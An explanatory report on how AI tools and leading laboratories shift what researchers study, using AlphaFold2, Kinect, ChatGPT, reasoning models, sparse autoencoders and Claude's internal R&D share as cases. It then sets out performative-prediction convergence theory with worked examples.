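The total number of experiments can stay flat while their subjects change. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) tracked 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 to see which experiments became more or less common. For each protein they calculated *coverage*, the share of its amino acids whose positions AlphaFold2 predicts with a confidence of at least 70 out of 100. They then tested whether deposits rose more after 2021 for proteins with high coverage, controlling for protein size, family, medical interest and earlier research.

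The table gives their estimates for a protein with full coverage compared with one that has none.

| Kind of deposit | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All deposits | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins already solved before 2017 | +64% |
| A new shape of a known protein | +41% |
| A protein bound to a biologically relevant molecule | +22% |
| The first structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
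| A fold unlike any in the archive | −62% |

Average coverage is 87% and few proteins are near zero, so these figures extrapolate beyond most of the data. Between the top and bottom quarters of proteins by coverage, the difference is 14% for all deposits and 21% for further structures of solved proteins. All of these figures compare proteins with one another, so the total number of deposits could have stayed flat.

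Mohnen and Gans explain the pattern with two opposing effects. Predicting a protein's shape lowers the value of experiments that would have revealed the shape, and it lowers the cost of experiments that need the shape as a starting point. For example, measuring the shape of an unfamiliar protein might be worth 10 units to a laboratory and cost 8. Once a good prediction exists, the measurement might be worth only 4 and cost 6, so the laboratory drops it. Finding out how a drug binds to a protein might also be worth 10 but cost 11 without the prediction. The prediction does not show how the drug binds, but it could cut the cost to 7, so the laboratory goes ahead.

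Much of the extra work was on existing subjects. The number of further structures of proteins that a laboratory had already worked on rose by 138%, compared with 58% for solved proteins that were new to it.

These experiments matter to AI developers because prediction systems learn from the archive. The release therefore started a loop:

1. For decades, laboratories chose which proteins to measure. They favoured ones that were medically important, easy to handle or similar to proteins already solved.
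2. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 of the resulting structures, along with the amino-acid sequences of related proteins and some of the system's own confident predictions.
3. The predictions were good for most proteins but weaker for those with few known relatives.
4. Laboratories responded by running more experiments on the movements and partners of familiar proteins. For well-predicted proteins, they deposited fewer structures from new families or with new folds.
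5. These results entered the archive, where developers of later systems can train on them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, so data on binding are what a system of that kind needs.
6. A later system's predictions will change again which experiments are worth running.

Mohnen and Gans estimated the change in the fourth step and in what reached the archive. They did not test whether later systems became better or worse, which could depend on the task. For example, the change may help a system that predicts binding but hurt one that has to handle unfamiliar folds.

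They also point out that laboratories have little reason to consider the needs of future systems. If a structure from an unexplored family would be worth 5 units to later developers but the laboratory captures only a fifth of that, its reward is 4 units too low. A funder could make up the difference.

In the language of performative prediction, AlphaFold2 changed the distribution map's output by changing which proteins people measured, but it had no effect on how those proteins fold. A payoff predictor can affect both which projects people try and how well those projects turn out. Predicting a structure wrongly cannot make it true, though the error may last longer where nobody runs an experiment.

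Sun and colleagues found some evidence that experimenters who start from a prediction are not copying its mistakes into the archive. Structures from papers citing AlphaFold2 fit their X-ray data less well on average, but the difference disappears among structures with data of the same resolution. Researchers seem to have used the tool on harder cases without recording worse results.

### Two answers about novelty

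Sun and colleagues also studied the experimenters, and their conclusion about new protein families was almost the opposite of Mohnen and Gans's. Using 245,396 structures, they found that the share of projects on new families had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after the release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among proteins with confident predictions, where Mohnen and Gans found fewer new families.

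Some of the disagreement may come from how each team treats the earlier decline. Suppose new families make up 60%, 58%, 56% and 54% of projects in the four years before a release, then stay at 54% for four years. Comparing the averages for the two periods shows a loss of 3 points, from 57% to 54%. If the old trend had continued, the second average would have been 49%, so comparing with the trend shows a gain of 5 points. Sun and colleagues extend the trend. Mohnen and Gans compare averages across proteins with different coverage, after adjusting for what those proteins were like before the release.

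Mohnen and Gans estimated that full coverage cut the yearly chance of a first structure for an unsolved protein by 31%. But they also found a fall when they repeated the test with a pretend release in 2016, which is evidence that an earlier decline affects at least this result. They therefore claim only that first structures did not increase, and that the remaining ones moved closer to proteins already solved.

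Extending a trend is also unreliable, because a share cannot fall forever and might have levelled off anyway. The teams also define a family differently. Mohnen and Gans group proteins that share at least 50% of their sequence, while Sun and colleagues require 70%, so a protein can be new under Sun and colleagues' definition but familiar under Mohnen and Gans's. It remains unclear whether the release led experimenters towards unfamiliar proteins or away from them. The growth in further work on solved proteins is much better established, because it held up in the pretend-release test.

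The conflict with Hill and Stein is smaller than it seems. In their study, proteins with unsolved structures gained attention from biologists who study what proteins do, and these biologists can use a predicted structure without measuring one.

### A games accessory that redirected computing research

Microsoft's Kinect shows that a company can redirect research without meaning to. It was a motion-sensing camera for the Xbox games console, launched in November 2010 for $150. Cameras that record depth had cost researchers $10,000 to $20,000, and they had to write complicated software to interpret the images. Kinect did much of this interpretation automatically.

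At first Kinect worked only with Microsoft's Xbox 360 console. An electronics company offered a prize for software that would connect it to other devices, and Microsoft threatened to involve the police. A Spanish student, Héctor Martín, won the prize a week after Kinect's launch. Within ten days after he released the software, Microsoft announced that it would not take legal action against people who adapted the device.

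Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used computer science and electrical engineering publications from 2007 to 2014 to study what followed the launch of Kinect. They compared researchers who worked on motion sensing with others who had similar records before the launch. The motion-sensing researchers published more, covered a wider range of topics and moved further from their earlier work. The effects were larger for people who had not worked on motion sensing before. One researcher who had specialised in sound waves began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

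The larger effect for newcomers should be treated with some caution, because Furman and Teodoridis counted people as newcomers if they began publishing on motion sensing after the launch. Everyone in that group had therefore changed topic by definition. Researchers already working in the area are a fairer test, because they qualified for their group before Kinect existed. They also moved into new subjects.

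AlphaFold2 and Kinect both arrived suddenly, cost little and could be used by people without specialist training. But DeepMind set out to help biologists, while Microsoft wanted to compete with Nintendo and Sony. Microsoft's performative power over computing research therefore included the power to sell a gaming device and to decide whether to sue the people who took it apart, both of which an investigator would have missed by listing only the company's research decisions.

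### A rough lower bound on DeepMind's power

Hill and Stein did not estimate performative power, but their figures allow a rough lower bound. The calculation below divides protein research into two topics, proteins with a structure measured before the release and those without. Each paper counts once, split equally among the proteins it concerns.

| | Solved proteins | Unsolved proteins | Unsolved share of papers |
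|---|---|---|---|
| Number of proteins | 43,855 | 502,791 | |
| Papers per protein, 2017–2020 | 2.50 | 0.17 | |
| Total papers | 109,600 | 85,500 | 43.8% |
| With the 22% relative rise | 109,600 | 104,300 | 48.8% |

The 22% is Hill and Stein's estimate for papers counted in this way, averaged over 2022 to 2024. The share of work on unsolved proteins rises by 5 percentage points, a total variation distance of 0.05. Since the effect of one action is a lower bound on P, DeepMind's performative power over this field was at least about 0.05, if several assumptions hold:

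- Without the release, the ratio between papers about unsolved and solved proteins would have stayed where it was in 2017–2020.
- DeepMind's default course was to keep AlphaFold2 and its predictions private, and nobody else would have released anything as useful by 2024.
- The database is a fair sample of researchers' work, and its delays affect both kinds of protein equally.
- The population is everyone who writes such papers, weighted by how much they write, and the release changed neither who they are nor their relative output.
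- DeepMind's own staff wrote too few of the papers to matter.

The assumption about rivals is the most doubtful. If another group would have released equally good predictions in 2023, the bound for 2024 would be much smaller.

Some of the extra papers about unsolved proteins may have replaced papers about solved ones. This is a minor problem here, because the share depends only on the ratio between the two kinds of paper.

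Other ways of counting papers give 0.04 or 0.05, and sampling error alone puts the main figure between 0.04 and 0.06. The figure for 2024 alone, when the relative rise was 35% to 40%, is about 0.08. Sun and colleagues' 5.22 points would also come to 0.05 for papers that draw on structural knowledge. This is a useful check because it uses different papers and a different comparison group, but it depends just as much on the assumption about rivals.

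The shift of one paper in twenty, which may seem small for a tool that won its developers a Nobel Prize, leaves out some of AlphaFold2's effects. The measure uses only two topics, so it doesn't count a biologist who switches from one unsolved protein to another. It also doesn't count anyone who used AlphaFold2 to do the same research better.

### The tool or the choice of topic

A laboratory can influence others by giving them something useful or by showing what it thinks is worth working on. DeepMind did both with AlphaFold. Its choice to work on protein structure may have persuaded other people that the problem was ripe for AI, and years later DeepMind gave the tool away.

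The AlphaFold studies mainly identify the effect of the tool. Hill and Stein compare solved with unsolved proteins, and Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted with badly predicted ones. DeepMind's interest in protein structure was the same for all of them, so its effect cancels out. If that interest had drawn a thousand computer scientists into biology, neither comparison would show it unless the newcomers preferred one kind of protein. Sun and colleagues' comparison with past trends could include such an effect but could not separate it from the tool's. Kinect is a purer case of a tool's effect, because Microsoft sold it as a games accessory, with no message about what computer scientists should study.

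Measuring the effect of topic choice alone would require a laboratory that publicly took up a subject and gave outsiders nothing to use. The first AlphaFold comes a little closer, because DeepMind released its code but no database of predictions. Hill and Stein cite a study by Gabriel Cavalli, who found that academic protein-prediction laboratories led by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists. But outsiders could also learn from a published method and a striking result, so they were not responding only to DeepMind's choice of topic.

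A payoff predictor's forecast first affects what a laboratory decides to work on, so it matters whether outsiders respond mainly to the laboratory's tools or also follow its choice of topic. If they respond mainly to tools, a forecast that never leads to a usable release may have little effect on them, however famous the laboratory is. But they may start to shift their own work as soon as the laboratory advertises jobs on a topic if they also follow its choices.

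## How much leading AI laboratories move AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek build many of the models that other AI researchers study, so their choices very likely affect the field, but the size of the effect is unknown. Nearly all the evidence is descriptive, covering who writes papers, who earns citations and which topics grow after a famous release. No published study seems to estimate how far one of these laboratories changed what outside AI researchers work on, as Hill and Stein did for AlphaFold's effect on protein research. The closest study examined Meta's release of a language model, but it measured how active researchers were rather than what they chose to study.

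### Companies build the models, universities write the papers

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%), and universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand. It includes 19 models from OpenAI, 12 from Google, seven from Anthropic and four from DeepSeek. Industry has led for several years. MIT Sloan describes earlier work by Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed, who found that companies built the largest models of any given year 96% of the time and that industry's models were on average 29 times the size of academia's.

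Universities wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and companies wrote 11.5%. Among each year's 100 most-cited papers, the number from industry fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. Part of that fall may come from how papers are counted. Google alone had its name on seven of the 100 in 2024, so the count of six must leave out papers that company staff wrote with people elsewhere.

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But it breaks down the total by chip supplier, with Nvidia's share at over 60%, rather than by who uses the chips. The most useful data for this section, such as how much computing OpenAI has for research or how much all universities have together, is missing.

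Even an exact figure for a laboratory's computing power would not measure its influence. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 50,000 chips, and 100 university groups read about it. Five follow because they can find a version of the question that needs less computing, and fifteen drop the topic because they can't compete. Twenty of the 100 groups have changed direction, so the effect on the field is 0.2, and three-quarters of that comes from groups leaving the topic. If all 100 had ignored the news, the effect would be zero, even though the laboratory had the same number of chips.

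The share of papers can also understate companies' influence. A university paper that tests whether GPT-4 can do arithmetic counts towards academia's 68.1%, even though OpenAI made the model it studies. Academia's share would be the same whether a few companies determined most of its research subjects or academics chose their own.

Citations are a slightly closer measure of influence, and they favour industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies receive more citations, draw more on work from their own circle and lean more towards recent work. But the higher citation counts may arise because companies fund people who were already working on popular subjects. HKU's *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, an analysis of 399,881 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, treats citations as a measure of attention only. To measure whether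 a paper redirected later work, it uses a "disruption index", which is high when later authors cite the paper without also citing the work it built on. This is a better test of influence, but it can't be used to tell whether somebody else would have written the same paper a month later.

In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found that universities and companies collaborated less than they would if paired by chance, in every major subfield. Any influence the laboratories have on outsiders probably comes mostly through published results, products and tools rather than through coauthorship.

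### Language models after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts topics in 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences, using keywords that a program extracted from each paper. The shares below are calculated from those counts.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 8,733 | 12,121 | 19,800 |
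| Language-model papers | under 340 | 944 | 3,720 |
| Share of all papers | under 4% | 8% | 19% |
| Diffusion-model papers | 128 | 757 | 2,101 |
| Share of all papers | 1.5% | 6% | 11% |

Language models' share of papers rose by about 15 percentage points in three years. Khanbayov and Kurban do not attribute the growth to any cause, with good reason. The submission deadlines for two of the five 2023 conferences, ICLR and CVPR, fell before ChatGPT came out, so it can't have prompted those papers. The counts also include the laboratories' own work. And the conferences more than doubled in size, so newcomers could account for the whole change. If established authors had written exactly what they wrote in 2022, only about 31% of the additional papers would need to be about language models to produce the 2025 total.

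Some of the growth is probably also relabelling. A team that built a translation system in 2019 may do the same job with a language model today, and its papers would then match the keyword even though the team has changed its method and not its topic.

The main rival explanation is that language models were becoming useful anyway. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, several other companies were training large models, and Google had announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021. If a competitor would have launched a popular chatbot six months later, ChatGPT's effect on papers published in 2025 could be small, even if it greatly changed those published in 2023.

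Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can serve as a comparison because they took off in the same years. They gained 9 points. Subtracting that from 15 leaves 6, which as an event study would put OpenAI's performative power at 0.06 or more. This estimate is not very reliable. OpenAI released a diffusion-based image generator, DALL·E 2, in 2022, so the subtraction may remove some of OpenAI's own influence. Other companies' releases also helped both topics grow.

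A better comparison would use mainland China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. An investigator could match researchers there with researchers elsewhere who had written on the same topics before the launch. If both groups shifted their research to language models equally fast, access to the product mattered little, although news of its success could still have influenced both. Researchers in mainland China who used ChatGPT through foreign connections would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

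### Reasoning after o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, but did not publish the details of the training. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, and published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a description of the training.

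The two releases come close to separating the effect of a laboratory's choice of topic from the effect of its tools. For four months, outsiders knew that OpenAI had chosen reinforcement learning for reasoning and that it had worked, but they had no model or method to build on. The second release gave them both. A monthly count of outside preprints across the two dates would show which release researchers responded to.

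The conference data are too coarse to isolate R1's effect on research. Khanbayov and Kurban found that reinforcement learning as a whole grew smoothly, but that category also includes work on robots and game-playing. Of the five conferences they studied, only NeurIPS had a 2025 submission deadline more than about a month after R1's release. They list "reasoning and test-time compute" among the topics likely to surge between 2026 and 2028. Their method uses four criteria set on data up to 2021. When they applied it to later years, 27% of the topics it flagged went on to surge, compared with 13.5% of all topics, and 63% of the surges were in topics it had flagged. Those forecasts were made retrospectively, so they could not have influenced researchers at the time. The new list is public, so if its topics do surge, part of the reason may be that researchers followed it.

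A common cause is plausible here too. By late 2024, the underlying language models may have become good enough for reinforcement learning to work on them. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similar recipe in the same week as R1, which suggests that outsiders would have had one soon anyway.

One test would compare the growth of research on reinforcement learning with that of research on other ways of improving reasoning, such as training a model on worked solutions. Better underlying models should help both approaches, so much faster growth in reinforcement learning research after the releases would suggest that the laboratories influenced it. But researchers also used R1 to write worked solutions for training other models, so DeepSeek increased research on the comparison topic too, and the test would understate its influence.

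### Sparse autoencoders, taken up and put down

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. One of their tools is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, each ideally understandable to a person. Anthropic published an influential study of the technique in October 2023.

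In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a progress update that it described as inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates. One of the team's two main goals was to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models. Laboratories rarely acknowledge each other's influence so openly, but the team credited Anthropic for the format of the update, not the topic, which it could have chosen independently.

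In 2025 the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests that differed from those in the training data. A linear probe, which is much simpler and needs less computation, did better. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga described the team's post about this as the turning point for the field.

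DeepMind presented evidence with its announcement, though, and other researchers had evidence too. The same observer cites a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, who found that the usual way of labelling features worked about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. An outsider who gave up on the technique that spring may have been persuaded by either result, or by a failed experiment of their own.

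The scope of DeepMind's experiments offers a way to separate the effect of its decision from that of the evidence. Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected publicly that the experiments did not test whether sparse autoencoders break a model's activity into understandable parts. He argued that even a perfect decomposition might not make a better detector. People who used the technique to find understandable parts therefore learned little from DeepMind's result. If they abandoned it at the same rate as people who were building detectors, the laboratory's decision probably influenced them. If only the detector builders left, the evidence was the more likely reason.

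No dated count of outside papers on sparse autoencoders seems to exist for either turn, and a simple count would be hard to interpret. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the technique on artificial data whose true features they knew, and it recovered only 9% of them. They also mention a growing number of negative results. Papers reporting such results would add to the count, so it could rise while researchers lose confidence in the method.

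### Influence through tools

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain that the cost of training a full set of sparse autoencoders limited research outside industry. For that reason, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of two of its open models and selected layers of a third. The release made this line of research cheap on the models Google had chosen, but researchers who worked on other companies' models still had to pay to train their own autoencoders.

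The study of Meta mentioned above, *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), also concerns a tool. In 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers could use themselves. Habibi linked AI papers to records from the code-sharing site GitHub and, using a difference-in-differences design, found that language-model researchers' activity rose significantly after the release. Habibi warns that the data and design do not support strong causal claims. LLaMA came out less than three months after ChatGPT, when these researchers had other reasons to be more active.

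His design also selects researchers by their work on language models. It can show whether those people did more of that work, but it would miss someone who left computer vision to join them. Performative power depends on such moves. An investigator could use much of the same data to find researchers who had never written about language models before LLaMA, and count how many began to build on it. The comparison group would need to be equally exposed to ChatGPT but unable to use LLaMA, perhaps because they lacked the computers to run it.

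AI laboratories also supply writing tools. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined proposals to two US funding agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, and measured how far each proposal's topic was from those of the same investigator's proposals in the previous two years. Proposals with more signs of language-model involvement were no further from the investigator's earlier proposals than the rest. Many investigators may have used the models only to polish their prose, which would give them little reason to change topic. The test would also miss a shift in which everyone moves their usual distance but towards the same topics.

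### Individual gains and a narrower range of topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for such a narrowing on a much larger scale. They used a language model to find research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers. When they compared its results with experts' labels, the model scored 0.875 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

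Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But AI adoption is also associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. Scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive or better funded, so the tools probably don't account for all of the individual differences.

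None of this measures the effect of OpenAI or any other single laboratory. According to Physics World, the study's papers come from physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, and date from 1980 to 2025. AI research is not among those fields, and most of that period came before today's leading laboratories existed. The study also groups AI methods from many sources, so a neural network built by a physicist counts the same as a DeepMind product. To isolate one laboratory's effect, researchers would have to compare scientists who could use its tool with similar scientists who could not.

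A narrower range of topics also differs from performative power, which measures how far scientists move. A tool that draws scientists from crowded topics into neglected ones moves them just as far as a tool that does the opposite, but it widens the range. AlphaFold seems to have had that effect on research into what proteins do. So even a causal estimate of the average effect across all AI tools could have the wrong sign for a particular laboratory.

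### What secrecy hides

By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and only four with open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters or the amount of training data for several of their largest models.

If a laboratory moves a hundred people to a new approach and publishes nothing about it, its results can't influence other researchers, although they may notice its job advertisements or guess the approach from how its products behave. They may also spend a year on an idea that the laboratory has already tried and dropped. If the laboratory normally publishes, the effect of keeping that failure private is the loss of the other work those researchers would have done had they known about it.

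Habibi compared major new models with the best open model available at the time. For every 10 points by which a new model beat the open one on a 100-point benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. This suggests that the models that could most change what outsiders work on are the least likely to reach them in a form whose inner workings they can study.

Secrecy also withholds information that investigators need. An event study requires a dated action, and listing what a laboratory could do requires some knowledge of what it has. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was to remove "confidential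 information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason suggests Anthropic believes publication would change what its competitors do. If it is right, its performative power over them is larger than its visible effect, because performative power includes effects it could have but hasn't had. But the company may overestimate the value of its secrets, and speeding up rivals would not necessarily change their direction.

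### When the model helps to choose

AI systems are taking over part of the work inside the laboratories. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. At least 90% of the work involved close collaboration with AI, and Claude did none of it entirely alone. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

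*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The 26% therefore depends on a Claude model's assessment of work done by Claude models. It is also a share of tasks, and running an experiment is a different task from deciding which experiment is worth a month of work.

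People still make most of the large decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that staff set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, although agents now carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Smaller decisions are starting to shift to AI. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

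Researchers outside the laboratories use the same few models. If they begin to ask these models which project to try next, each model becomes a payoff predictor for thousands of people at once, and its developer gains a new way to influence what they work on. Suppose 60 of 100 outside researchers consult one model, and a new version leads each of them to move a fifth of their work from one topic to another. The average change across all 100 is 0.12, without any paper, tool or announcement about either topic. The developer might not intend the change or even notice it.

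Ten groups that take their forecasts from one model are less independent than ten groups that each make their own. They would tend to share the model's mistakes, and no one could tell from a single group's results how much of the groups' agreement came from the model.

The developer could measure this influence far more easily than anyone has measured the influence of ChatGPT or R1. It could give a randomly chosen half of research groups a different version of the model and compare the two halves' projects a year later. The comparison would be harder if researchers copied colleagues in the other half, but the developer would know exactly what it had changed and when, which outsiders usually don't.

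## How much influence one laboratory can have before retraining may not settle

Retraining settled in the example of directions A and B because the field responded only weakly to the laboratory's forecasts. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues defines "weakly" exactly, so we can calculate how much influence a laboratory can have before retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle.

### The theorem

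*Sensitivity*, written ε, measures how strongly the data respond to the predictor. It requires a distance between two distributions, and Perdomo and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, W, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W is the least work that turns one pile into the other, counting work as the amount moved times the distance moved. Suppose 60% of projects succeed under one forecast and 70% under another, and the distance between a failure and a success is 1. Turning a tenth of the projects from failures into successes is enough, so W is 0.1. The distribution map D has sensitivity ε if

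W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

for every pair of predictors θ and φ. The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of parameters, so ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the predictor.

The theorem also depends on the slope of the loss, ∇ℓ(z; θ), which is the rate at which the loss on a data point z changes as the parameters change. At the best predictor for a set of data, the average slope is zero. A loss is *strongly convex* with constant γ if, for every data point,

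ℓ(z; φ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(φ − θ) + (γ/2)‖φ − θ‖².

The last term means that the loss curves upwards at least as much as a parabola whose slope rises by γ for each unit the parameters move, so it has one clear minimum. If the bottom of the curve were nearly flat, a slight change in the data could move the best predictor a long way.

A loss is *smooth* in the data with constant β if moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most β:

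‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, combine the three constants into one number, ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, exactly one predictor is performatively stable, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

Here θ_PS is the stable predictor and t counts the rounds of retraining. After each round, the distance to θ_PS is at most ρ times what it was before.

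For squared error, (y − θ)², the slope is 2(θ − y). It changes by 2 for each unit of θ or y, so β and γ are both 2 and ρ equals ε. Retraining therefore settles if any change in the forecast moves outcomes by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change.

A laboratory can't avoid the condition by measuring its parameters in different units. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that doubling the scale of the parameters halves ε but doubles β/γ, so ρ doesn't change.

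### Why the forecasts move closer together

Let G(θ) be the predictor that retraining produces from the data observed under θ. The proof compares G(θ) and G(φ) for two different predictors, θ and φ. The steps below follow a short version by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the data observed under θ and under φ are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart.
2. On the data from φ, the average slope at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the best predictor for those data.
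3. Keep the predictor G(φ) but replace the data with those from θ. By smoothness, the average slope changes by at most β times the distance between the datasets, so it is now at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
4. On the data from θ, the slope is zero at G(θ), and strong convexity makes it rise by at least γ for each unit of distance from there. At G(φ) it is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.
5. Steps 3 and 4 put an upper and a lower limit on the same slope, so γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖. Dividing by γ gives ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖.

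If the best predictor lies at the edge of the permitted range, the slope there may not be zero, but a slightly longer argument gives the same result.

When ρ is below 1, retraining therefore brings any two predictors closer together. This includes a predictor and its successor, so each revision is at most ρ times the size of the last. The revisions add up to a finite total, so the predictors approach a limit, which is stable. There cannot be two stable predictors, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

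The value of ρ also limits how long retraining takes to settle. Removing nine-tenths of the initial distance takes at most five rounds when ρ is 0.6, but it can take 22 when ρ is 0.9. A website could complete 22 rounds in a few months. A laboratory that waits three years for the field to respond to each forecast would need 66 years, and by then the question it was forecasting would probably no longer be relevant.

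The proof also assumes that the forecaster sees the whole distribution, whereas a laboratory sees a limited number of projects. For limited samples, Perdomo and colleagues need ρ below one half, and they guarantee only that the predictor ends up near the stable one. The number of data points they need grows exponentially with the number of features. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues later removed this exponential requirement. They showed that a predictor updated after every data point still converges when ρ is below 1, provided the noise stays within limits.

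### What the condition leaves open

Retraining settles if ρ is below 1, but it can also settle when ρ is higher. Suppose more attention makes a direction's results more variable without changing their average, so that half the outcomes are a + kθ and half are a − kθ. With squared error, ρ equals k, which could be 10. But the best forecast is the average, which stays at a, so retraining settles after one round.

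The credit-scoring simulation of Perdomo and colleagues also shows that retraining can settle when the proven condition for it is not met. They used 18,357 loan records and let applicants adjust three of ten features to look less risky. When the predictor was fully refitted each round, it settled within a few rounds if applicants adjusted little, and failed to settle if they adjusted a lot. A variant that moves the predictor one small step per round also settled when the response was weak, although none of the settings they tried met the condition under which they had proved it would settle.

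Still, each part of the condition rules out real failures, so nobody can simply relax it. Perdomo and colleagues give an example without strong convexity. The loss is yθ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. For a fixed y, the loss is a straight line in θ with its lowest point at one end, so the best predictor is −1 whenever y is positive and 1 whenever y is negative. Retraining then jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) adds that the existing bounds are the best possible for retraining on only the latest data, but that including earlier datasets can make retraining settle for a broader class of problems.

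A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in the network's parameters, so the theorem as stated does not cover the language models that Wen, Tong and their colleagues trained to forecast research. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by measuring sensitivity to changes in the predictions rather than the parameters. This makes sense because two networks with very different parameters can make the same forecasts, and people respond only to the forecasts. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the prediction, as squared error is.

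In return, they need a stricter measure of distance between datasets, which becomes infinite if a kind of data that appears under one predictor is absent under another. That could easily happen in research. If a bad forecast leads everyone to abandon demonstrations in robotics, the next record contains no demonstration projects, and this version of the guarantee no longer applies.

### One laboratory's share of the influence

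A single number is enough to show how a laboratory's influence enters ρ. Let the forecast be the average payoff of a research direction, and let a be the payoff it would have if the laboratory had no influence. Let κ be the change in average payoff per unit of forecast if the whole field responded to this laboratory, and let s be the share of that influence the laboratory actually has. The average payoff is then a + sκ times the forecast. With squared error the best forecast is the average, so retraining gives

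new forecast = a + sκ × old forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues use the same equation, with a equal to 1 and a single number in place of sκ, to show that retraining can fail once ρ reaches 1. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) justify splitting that number into two factors. They prove that if only a fraction of the data responds to the predictor and the rest comes from a source it cannot affect, ρ is multiplied by that fraction. In the mixture economy, where C firms divide the population equally, s would be 1/C for a firm acting alone.

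Each round multiplies the distance to the stable forecast by |sκ|, so retraining converges to a/(1 − sκ) when |sκ| is below 1. The critical share is 1/|κ|, which is one half when κ is 2 and one quarter when κ is 4. If κ is between −1 and 1, retraining settles even if one laboratory has all the influence. The table sets a to 1 and starts from a forecast of 1.

| s | κ | sκ | Successive forecasts | What happens |
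|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1, 1.60, 1.96, 2.18 | Settles at 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rises by 1 every round |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 1, 2.20, 3.64, 5.37 | Rises faster and faster |
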